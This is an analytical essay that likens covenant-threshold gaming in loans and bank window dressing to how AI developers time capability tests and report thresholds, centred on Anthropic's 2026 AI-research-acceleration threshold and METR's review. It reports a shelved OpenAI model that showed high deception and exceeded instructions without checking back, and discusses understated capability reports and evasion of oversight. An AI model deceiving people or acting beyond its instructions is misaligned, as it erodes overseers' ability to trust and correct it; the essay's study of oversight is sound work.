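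### Definitions of AGI and of high-risk systems

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft is closer to a loan covenant, because real control rights depended on a definition and each side had to agree to any change. Microsoft's license excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. This reversed the usual incentive to stay short of the threshold, since OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft stood to lose its access to the technology. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test, under which AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration,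 and extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 even if AGI came sooner. A further amendment in April 2026 made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of its technical progress. Each revision made the contract depend less on OpenAI's own judgment, as one would expect when Microsoft could refuse to sign a definition that put it at risk.

A provider can sometimes exempt its own product from the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act by how it describes the product. The Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, that normally count as high-risk and bring extensive duties. Article 6 exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human decision. Systems that profile individuals are never exempt. Legislators wanted to spare trivial software, but providers decide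 for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must document their reasoning but don't need approval before selling the product. More than a hundred civil-society organizations called this a loophole in 2023 and asked legislators to close it. A provider of software that summarizes loan applications could describe the summaries as preparatory, even if bank staff nearly always follow them. The result would resemble the "null compliance" with New York's earlier AI rule. A low count of declared high-risk systems could mean that few exist or that many providers had exempted themselves, and the only way to tell would be to read the providers' assessments.

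## Choosing when the threshold is tested

A firm's net worth changes every day, but a covenant usually tests it only at the end of the quarter. A borrower that must keep $100 million can fall to $98 million in February without a breach if it is back at $100 million on March 31. In timing management, a party uses this gap by bringing the metric back to the safe side for the day of the test, moving the test, or keeping it from taking place. This tends to take little effort, because the metric has to be on the safe side only for a day.

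### Covenants that apply only when a credit line is in use

Some borrowers can avoid a covenant test by limiting how much they have borrowed on the test date. *Covenant-Lite Loans* (Goodison and Wagner, 2019) describes loans with no regular financial tests, which made up about 80 percent of outstanding American loans to riskier companies at the end of 2018. Many come with a revolving credit line, which the company can draw, repay and draw again. The banks that provide this line often keep one covenant for themselves, called a springing covenant, that applies only if the company has drawn more than a set amount or share of the line on the test date.

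Suppose a company has $460 million of debt and $100 million of EBITDA, a debt-to-EBITDA ratio of 4.6. Its $100 million credit line sets a ceiling of 4.0 on that ratio, but the ceiling applies only if more than 40 percent of the line is drawn at the end of the quarter. The company has drawn $55 million. On March 30 it repays $16 million with cash it had set aside for suppliers, which leaves $39 million drawn, so the ceiling doesn't apply on March 31. On April 2 it draws the $16 million again and pays the suppliers. To meet the ceiling itself, it would have had to repay $60 million or raise EBITDA by $15 million. Even if it had borrowed the $16 million elsewhere at 12 percent a year, three days' interest would have been about $16,000.

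According to Goodison and Wagner, some lenders guard against this by making the company show that it meets the covenant, counting the new borrowing, before it can draw on the line again. The company in the example would still escape the test on March 31, but it couldn't borrow the $16 million again on April 2.

A researcher could detect this behavior by checking whether companies' borrowing clusters just below 40 percent of the credit line at quarter-end. The debt ratio would show no such cluster. A database that recorded the ceiling but not the condition attached to it would count the company as in breach, adding to the false breaches common in the loan data.

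### Amendments before an expected breach

A borrower that can't avoid the test can ask the lender to change the covenant before it takes place. If the borrower forecasts in February that its ratio will be 4.1 against a ceiling of 4.0, it can negotiate while it is still in good standing. If it waits until April, it will be in default, and the breach might put its other loans in default too. The lender may charge for the change either way, and may prefer to hear about the problem early.

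Such amendments are hard to count. Luneva read the loan contracts of a random sample of American firms and found that the parties had amended a financial covenant in 28.9 percent of loans, mostly within a year of signing. In 42.6 percent of the amendments, the borrower had not violated any covenant. But amendments tightened covenants more often than they loosened them, so only some of these borrowers can have been avoiding a breach. In Luneva's model, an amendment costs an average firm about $4 million, while the expected loss if the wrong party ends up in control is about $136 million. These estimates depend on how share prices reacted to amendments, but the gap is wide enough to explain why firms and banks renegotiate early.

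The databases miss most of this. Dealscan shows that an amendment took place but not what it changed, and it records a few months' grace the same way as a covenant that tightens every year. The legal labels don't help either, because lawyers call temporary relief a waiver if the lender grants it after a breach and an amendment if the lender grants it beforehand. Only the contracts show which amendments came just before a test the borrower would have failed.

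### Banks that shrink at the end of the year

Global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the whole financial system, can lower their capital requirements by cutting their importance scores at the end of the year. Regulators score each large bank using 13 indicators, which banks report only as of the end of their business year (Naylor, 2024). The score puts a bank in one of several wide bands, and moving up a band adds between 0.5 and 1 percent of risk-weighted assets to its required capital. A bank with €800 billion of such assets and a score of 235 would lower its requirement by €4 billion if it cut its score to 229 on December 31, because the second band starts at 230. The scoring system seems to account for about half of the year-end fall in privately traded derivatives. That half has a face value of about €30 trillion, or 5 percent of the world total, although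 the money at risk is far less.

The large American banks dispute this reading. The Financial Services Forum's *GSIB scores and window dressing* argues that year-ends are unusual for many reasons, such as tax planning and renewing customer contracts, and that there is no incontrovertible evidence of window dressing (improving the figures just for the reporting date). This is a fair objection to using raw year-end figures as evidence, since about half of the fall in derivatives has some other cause.

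Tax planning explains the differences between banks less well. Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found that G-SIBs cut the exposures that count toward their scores about twice as much as other banks at year-end, then rebuilt them early in the new year. The cuts were largest at banks that were close to the edge of a band or already had high surcharges. Tax planning would not explain why a bank's distance from a regulatory line matters. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, likewise found larger effects at banks with more to gain and with balance sheets that were easier to adjust. In the EU, several G-SIBs have repeatedly cut their scores enough to lower their requirements, and a few banks appear to have escaped G-SIB designation in some years.

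Banks have a similar incentive every quarter where regulators check their leverage ratios, which compare capital with total assets, only at quarter-end. The economist Benjamin Munyan estimated in 2015 that foreign banks withdrew about $170 billion from one American market for short-term secured loans at each quarter-end. American banks, whose ratios used daily averages, had much less reason to do so. In the best-known case, which involved no regulatory threshold, Lehman Brothers moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of its second quarter of 2008. This let it report a leverage ratio of 12.1 instead of 13.9, according to the examiner in its bankruptcy.

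Banks actually do less business while these cuts last, which causes harm that a generous accounting estimate doesn't. *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework* (Torstensson and Welz, 2023) warns that markets work less well when big banks step back together, and that a shock at that moment could do more damage as a result. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, responded by consulting on replacing year-end figures with averages. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* reports that the committee asked about monthly, quarterly and daily averages and preferred daily ones. A bank that cut its derivatives by 10 percent for five days would lower its daily average for the year by only about 0.14 percent.

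### When AI developers test their models

A developer can't reduce a model's training compute before a year-end reporting date the way a bank can reduce its derivatives. Compute only accumulates, so a model that passes 10^25 operations in November will still be above the threshold on December 31. It is easier to time a test of the model's abilities. A developer can test a model in March, train it for another month and release it in May. The March score will accurately describe the earlier version, but nobody outside the company uses that version.

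Some evidence points to hurried or early testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers days instead of the months they once had, and that tests often used a near-final checkpoint instead of the released model. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the final versions. That may well be true, but readers of the results can't check it.

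The companies' early frameworks dealt with this by spacing tests according to effective compute, which counts gains from better training methods as well as raw compute. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post about the company's first policy, reports that OpenAI planned to test at least every time effective compute doubled. Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. Over a hundredfold increase, OpenAI would have tested six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* favored OpenAI's shorter interval because learning from examples in a prompt, an important ability, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase.

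A model's abilities can also improve after release without further training, as users find better prompts, connect it to new software and let it run for longer. The blogger Zvi argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team of testers can elicit every ability that internet users eventually will, so developers should set their thresholds with that in mind. Suppose a model scores 30 percent against a threshold of 35, better tools add three points a month, and the developer retests after six months. The model crosses the threshold in less than two months and stays above it for more than four before the retest. To avoid crossing it before then, the model would have had to score 17 percent or less at release. Nobody knows the monthly gain in advance, which is a good reason to test more often.

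### Internal use before release

For years the main test date was a model's release, but a company's own staff may use the model for months before that, often with more access and fewer safeguards than customers get. A developer that tests only for release can therefore delay the test while getting much of the benefit of using the model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said that outside testers had finished only after broad internal deployment. Another said that outside tests for scheming, cyberattacks and awareness of being tested had taken place before broad internal deployment.

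Pre-deployment tests can also miss problems that long use reveals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, and later restored limited access. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi was glad that OpenAI had withdrawn a tool its staff liked, but thought it a bad sign that this counted as good news.

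The rules now cover more of these dates. The table compares California's law, the EU's code of practice (a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act), and OpenAI's practice in late 2026.

| Date | EU code of practice | California's law | OpenAI's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Lighter tests at points the developer chooses | No set test | A written safety argument before a large reinforcement-learning run continues (still being introduced) |
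| Before internal use | The developer may choose wider staff access as one of those points | The developer's framework must cover how it reviews risk before extensive internal use | An alignment test that can block use |
| Before release | Full risk assessment | Public report no later than release | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce severe risks |
| After release or at intervals | Updated report at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Summary of internal-use risks to the state every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | Monitoring for unauthorized actions |

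Both sets of rules give the developer a good deal of control over timing. It chooses the test points under the EU's code, and in California it can replace the three-month schedule with its own. OpenAI applies its legal compliance framework to models it has released, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the concern is a model getting around human oversight. Anthropic's February 2026 policy promised a risk report every three to six months, which at least sets a deadline that doesn't depend on a launch.

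OpenAI's practice has moved toward earlier tests. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions the alignment test before internal use, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, goes furthest, because it would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, though OpenAI treats a full safety case, like those used in aviation, as an aspiration. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* adds that each senior reviewer could veto a run, that someone from another team must write a dissenting report, and that training would pause automatically if urgent alerts went unanswered. Rules like these would make it much harder for a developer to train past a danger between tests, although the people holding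 the veto all work for the developer.

### Acting before the threshold is crossed

But developers have also applied safeguards before a test obliged them to, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI did with its ChatGPT agent that July. Anthropic kept the option of relaxing its ASL-3 safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time.

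The Astra case in August 2026 was more disruptive. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The same day, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The formal finding came on September 1, so the company had applied the stricter rules for 25 days without one. Two days later, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the release, at first to a limited set of organizations. Some of the slowdown was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, so not all of it can be counted as precaution over Astra's rating.

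Not every developer slowed down. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), only days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough for it to continue. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but outsiders couldn't compare the two companies because each chose its own tests and dates.

In September, OpenAI scrapped the October debut of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed a high level of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. This is good evidence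 that an internal test can stop a release, though the model failed a test of behavior rather than one of dangerous ability. OpenAI may also have given up less than it seems, because customers don't want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions.

### Caution or a way to avoid a finding

A cynical reading of precautionary safeguards is that they resemble a loan amendment obtained before a covenant is tested. The developer accepts some of the consequences of crossing the threshold but avoids a recorded finding that its model crossed it. It can then drop the safeguards later without reversing a finding. It can also launch sooner, because proving that a model is below the threshold may take weeks of tests, while a developer that assumes its model is above the threshold can launch as soon as the safeguards are ready. Wanting to launch sooner is harmless if the safeguards are the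 right ones.

A sincere explanation is at least as plausible. Tests near a threshold have wide margins of error, and waiting for certainty would leave the model under weaker safeguards. A developer that wanted to avoid the threshold could have reported an inconclusive result as "not shown to have crossed" and left its safeguards unchanged.

An observer can't tell a cautious developer from one trying to avoid a finding by early action alone, because both would take it. If a cautious developer acts early in 80 percent of doubtful cases and the other does so in 60 percent, an observer who began with even odds should put the chance of sincere caution at only 57 percent after seeing early action. If the cautious developer then makes a formal finding within a month 70 percent of the time, and the other only 20 percent, seeing that finding would raise the figure to about 82 percent. The percentages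 are invented, but they show why what a developer does after acting early is more informative than the early action itself.

By that standard, OpenAI's handling of Astra is better evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4. OpenAI finished its tests and declared the threshold crossed within a month. Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 without determining whether the model had crossed the threshold, eight days after narrowing the security standard. This doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding a finding, since the biological tests may have been harder to settle. But it would be hard to defend a company that kept several generations of models under "precautionary" safeguards and never finished the tests.

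How a company handles doubtful results would be a harder test of its sincerity when crossing the threshold would mean a halt, but there have been too few such cases to compare. An outside evaluator with access to company records could also learn more from one case than from a dozen announcements. The useful records would include a test plan dated before the first results, the reason for canceling any test after the safeguards were in place, and the evidence behind any later decision to remove them.

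## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research in 2026

METR had this kind of access at Anthropic from August to October 2026. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. That summer, the speedup was almost exactly at the threshold, according to internal figures. Anthropic said publicly in August that it had not reached the threshold, and in November it determined that it had.

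### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which no current model seems close to doing. The other is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline pace.

According to Zinner, the policy compares the current pace with two baselines: the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic meets the threshold if it will "observe or expect" such a doubling, so a forecast is enough. Allowing forecasts makes sense because by the time test scores show faster progress,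 the research behind them is already finished.

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose capability grows by 10 units a year, 5 from more training compute and 5 from better methods. If compute still contributes 5, better methods must contribute 15 to reach 20, three times as much as before. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labor. In Cotra's simple model, where the two matter equally, tripling the output of new methods without more computing power for experiments takes nine times the labor. Cotra's own range is four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten by now, because the easiest ideas are found first. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12 times on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence,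 but they show that researchers could feel many times faster while the company was still near the threshold.

### What Anthropic must do once it meets the threshold

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to several safety projects. It plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and for worrying behavior by staff or AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bug hunters do. Its risk reports must describe progress on these projects. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own. As GovAI notes, these measures include a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely.

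Crossing this threshold triggers duties for Anthropic but does not change who is in charge. The policy does not require a pause, and nobody outside the company gains a veto over its research. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned sale of shares to the public, explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect a majority of the board, while a company formed by the co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters.

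Crossing the threshold therefore has mild consequences compared with breaching a loan covenant, so Anthropic has less reason than a borrower to manage the metric. There could still be consequences outside the policy. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. After that appeal, the company may be reluctant to announce that it has doubled its own speed.

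### The survey behind the February report

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, because it could not do the work of an entry-level researcher. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The central question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace such a researcher within three months.

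METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, completed in the spring, found the survey inadequate, noting that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Sixteen people who all put the chance at 1 percent would have produced the same result as sixteen who all put it at 45 percent.

Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no.

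METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it read only summaries of the conversations. But checking only the high answers can lower the number of high answers but not raise it. If two of the five and two of the other eleven had misread the question, asking everybody again would still give five high answers, while asking only the five would give three.

The survey's framing may have had a similar effect. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". Most of these flaws would make the model look less capable. They don't show that anyone wanted that result, since a team that already expected a "no" could easily write such a survey without noticing the flaws.

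METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Its deeper objection was that the argument considered only full automation. If AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously even if AI could not fully replace any researcher.

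### The August report and the figure of 1.97

Anthropic published its next report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the 186-page document revealed a model more capable than any the company had released. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated its threshold for automated research since the previous report.

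This time Anthropic's argument was about pace. It wrote that its leading indicators, which should change before the scores of finished models do, pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but believed its models had since become a key factor in keeping the pace high.

METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator.

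"Less than 2" is true of both 1.97 and 1.2, so a reader of the public report could not tell which was closer. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to mean anything. If the baseline were 15 points a year on a capability index, 1.97 times that would be 29.55 points and double would be 30.

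In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that they had not. So METR's main criticism was that Anthropic had made its August answer sound more comfortable than it was, rather than that the answer was wrong.

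### How METR estimated the acceleration

On the same day, METR published a broader study based on data up to October, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The calculation compares how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

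acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025).

METR's main estimate is 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval as a probability distribution with a median of 1.9, the chance that the true value is above 2 is roughly 40 percent. The interval understates the uncertainty, because it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models.

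#### The baseline

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew METR's graph and put the recent trend at 29 points a year. A 1.9-fold acceleration implies an earlier pace of about 15.3 points a year. The table keeps the recent pace at 29 and changes only the baseline.

| Baseline pace (points a year) | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| 14.0 | 2.07 |
| 14.5 | 2.00 |
| 15.3 | 1.90 |
| 17.0 | 1.71 |
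| 20.0 | 1.45 |

A baseline only 0.8 points a year lower would be enough to reach the threshold. That is a difference of about 1.3 points over the 19-month baseline period, while dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between models that share a date on the graph.

The baseline could shift by more than that. METR notes that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it was. The policy's wording also suggests a higher baseline, because it specifies the fastest extended progress without much help from AI, not the average. METR also judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. If several months at that faster pace count as extended progress without AI, they belong in the baseline, and a baseline of 20 points would lower the acceleration to 1.45. But if AI was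 already helping substantially before October 2025, the measured baseline is too high and the true acceleration is larger than 1.9.

#### The models

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure in one of the company's system cards, to about 1.9. Anyone who could see only released models would have judged the company further from the threshold.

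Adding models from other developers instead lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier scores or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. dprkay suggests that the data fit well with one large jump, when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A single jump would matter less than a lasting change of pace because it might not happen again. METR thinks a jump alone is unlikely because the newer unreleased models continue the faster trend.

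#### The difficulty of the tasks

Converting percentage scores on a benchmark into an amount of progress requires an assumption about how the difficulty of its tasks is distributed. Suppose successive models raise the score from 50 to 70 percent in one year and from 70 to 90 percent in the next. If the tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, progress was equal in both years. If difficulty follows a bell curve, there are fewer tasks at the hard end, so the models had to cover a wider range of difficulty to gain the last 20 points, and the second year's progress was about 1.4 times the first year's.

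When METR varied this kind of assumption, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The problem gets worse as models approach full marks on a benchmark, as Anthropic's increasingly do.

METR therefore supplemented the index with internal data and about fifteen interviews. From these, most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace were 1.9 times the baseline, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7 times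 the baseline. The policy requires only that automation be a substantial part of a doubling, so the dispute is almost entirely about whether the pace has doubled.

Cotra concluded from the public report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

### From "imminently" to "met"

Anthropic was preparing its share sale while METR worked. Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's prospectus, which show how the company's assessment changed. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

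The November 2 version also addressed the possibility of Claude designing and building its successors. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports that Anthropic had no plan for safely letting Claude do this without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible, and that it was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

METR's two reports came out three days later. On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. On November 10, it filed another version of the prospectus, without the line about having designated no current model. Anthropic had now determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

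The two November statements are compatible because the first is about one model and the second is about where research is heading. Still, the distinction let Anthropic say the threshold had been crossed without conceding that any particular model was the cause or that its August assessment had been wrong. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

### Reluctance or uncertainty

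The case that Anthropic was reluctant to acknowledge crossing the threshold starts with its August report. Anthropic knew that its central estimate was just short of 2 and thought a higher value plausible, but the public version said only that the estimate was below the threshold. The company chose the indicators, the baseline and the wording of the threshold, which it had revised in July. It later disclosed the crossing in a prospectus, where few people who follow AI safety would normally look. thezvi argued that developers should honor their thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because that is the purpose of committing in advance.

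The other reading is that Anthropic was honestly unsure. Its estimate was just below the threshold and it had reason to think the estimate was too high, so "not yet" fairly summarized its belief. It gave METR the private version, including the sentence about plausibly exceeding 2, and METR was able to publish the discrepancy. Three months after the August report, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, when it could have kept waiting for better data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

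The second reading fits the whole record better. A company determined to stay below the threshold had an easy way to do so, since METR's range of defensible estimates goes down to 1.1 and most researchers who knew the data leaned toward "not crossed" in July. The August wording is a fault on either reading. Intended or not, it had the effect of mild reporting management, because the public learned less than the company knew about how close it was to the threshold.

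Anthropic's incentives in November were also mixed. It had a reason to disclose a crossing, because companies can face legal claims for leaving important risks out of a prospectus. Faster research may also appeal to investors, and Anthropic was about to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion. A borrower gains nothing by telling the market that it has broken a covenant, but crossing brought Anthropic only modest duties and possibly some benefit, so the company had little to lose by declaring it.

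An investigator can't tell from a single estimate of 1.97 whether Anthropic measured impartially or tried several indicators until one came out below 2. The investigator would also need to know which indicators Anthropic considered, whether it chose among them before seeing the results, and why the sentence about exceeding 2 appeared only in the private version.

Outsiders can't fill these gaps from METR's reports, because Anthropic had the right to redact them and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. This is a serious argument, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would spread the acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Mowshowitz would have preferred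 fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress obtain the full version.

The redactions matter even more for the November determination than for the estimate of 1.9, which outsiders can partly check against public scores. METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and Anthropic has not said which models it meant, how much acceleration it expects or when. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the forecasts had risen since August or Anthropic had only begun to count existing ones.

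## Rules that are harder to manage around

In the simple model of bunching, a party shifts its metric to stay short of the threshold if the gap it must close is no more than √(*B*/*c*), where *B* is its loss from crossing and *c* sets how fast the cost of shifting the metric rises. A remedy can lower *B*, raise *c*, or increase the chance of getting caught or the penalty for it. Moving the threshold does none of these, so parties cluster just short of the new one instead. But a rule-maker who knows roughly how far parties will shift the metric can choose where they cluster.

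### Official and shadow standards

Dye (2002), in *Classifications Manipulation and Nash Accounting Standards*, distinguishes the official standard in the rulebook from the shadow standard that firms actually meet. If borrowers need $100 million of net worth but can all inflate their reported figure by $2 million, the shadow standard is $98 million. A lender who wants a true $100 million has to write $102 million into the contract. A rule-maker who understands this can set the higher figure from the start, while one who doesn't may have to tighten the rule after seeing the results. Dye compares the two kinds of rule-maker and works out when official standards will gradually rise.

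In Dye's model, a stricter official standard always produces a stricter shadow standard. Laux and Stocken (2013), in *Accounting Standards, Regulatory Enforcement, and Investment Decisions*, show that tightening the official standard can backfire. In their model, a manager needs a favorable report to get a project funded, and a regulator may punish a false one. When a project's quality is hard to verify, the regulator can prove a large misstatement more easily than a small one. Raising the official standard makes every false report a larger misstatement, so managers become more careful. The shadow standard rises by less than the official one, so managers misreport over a wider range.

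Where quality is easy to verify, the size of a misstatement doesn't affect detection, and the stricter standard works mainly through its side effect on pay. Managers expect more penalties under the stricter standard, so the board has to offer a larger bonus to get them to look for projects at all. The larger bonus also gives them more reason to misreport, so the shadow standard falls.

Judgments about AI capabilities resemble the hard-to-verify case. A developer can defend calling a model "just below" a threshold when it is slightly above, but not when it is far above. Stricter thresholds should therefore help somewhat, even if more developers misstate their models' capabilities. Laux and Stocken conclude that the amount of manipulation is a poor measure of how well a standard works, because the best standard in this case leads to some manipulation.

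### A buffer that expects manipulation

The same idea is central to *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022). In one of its examples, a regulator wants to approve only cars that meet an emissions standard, and the manufacturer wants approval regardless. The manufacturer can secretly falsify what goes into the test, as some did with software that cut emissions only under test conditions. Falsification costs more the further the false result is from the true one. The regulator commits to the test's design before any falsification takes place.

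The best test sets an operational standard *ŝ* above the one the regulator really cares about. Anyone who reaches *ŝ* gets approval with probability *p*. A party at a lower level *s* gets it with probability

max{0, *p* − *γc*(*ŝ*|*s*)},

where *γc*(*ŝ*|*s*) is the cost of making *s* look like *ŝ*, as a fraction of what approval is worth. This leaves a party with some chance of approval exactly indifferent between cheating and accepting that chance. In the outcome that suits the regulator best, acceptable cars below *ŝ* cheat their way up to it, and unacceptable ones don't bother.

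How well this works depends on the cost of falsifying. If the cost is high, the regulator can approve every acceptable car and reject all the others. If it is moderate, the regulator has to approve some unacceptable cars to stop their makers from cheating. If it is low, the regulator also has to reject some acceptable cars.

The loan example illustrates the high-cost case, though its cost curve is different. Borrowers lose $2 million if they fall short of the covenant, and they can close a gap of at most $2 million. There are 40 borrowers in each $1 million band of net worth. With the covenant at $102 million, the 80 borrowers whose true net worth is between $100 million and $102 million close the gap, while those below $100 million find that too expensive and admit the breach. The 80 borrowers spend about $0.67 million each, or $53 million in total. If the covenant were at $100 million,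 the 80 borrowers just below that line would spend the same amount, and the lender would be misled about all of them.

This result requires the lender to know how much each borrower can raise its net worth to stay above the threshold. Suppose half the borrowers in each band can't or won't manage their net worth at all.

| Covenant level | Borrowers below $100 million that pass | Borrowers above $100 million that fail |
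|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 40 | 0 |
| $101 million | 20 | 20 |
| $102 million | 0 | 40 |

With the buffer, there are still 40 mistakes, but they now fall on sound borrowers that reported honestly. A lender might accept that, since it can waive a harmless breach. A regulator who expected AI developers to understate a dangerous-capability score by three points could similarly lower a 35 percent limit to 32. A developer that tested thoroughly and scored 33 would then have to add safeguards or halt, even though it had honestly shown that its model was below 35.

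A buffer doesn't help if moving the score takes almost no money or effort. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that when falsification takes none, a test gives useful information only if it can detect the falsification. The best test then has more than two possible results, and each counts for less as the signs of falsification grow. For an AI model, a low score after weeks of prompting and fine-tuning could count for more than the same score after one plain attempt.

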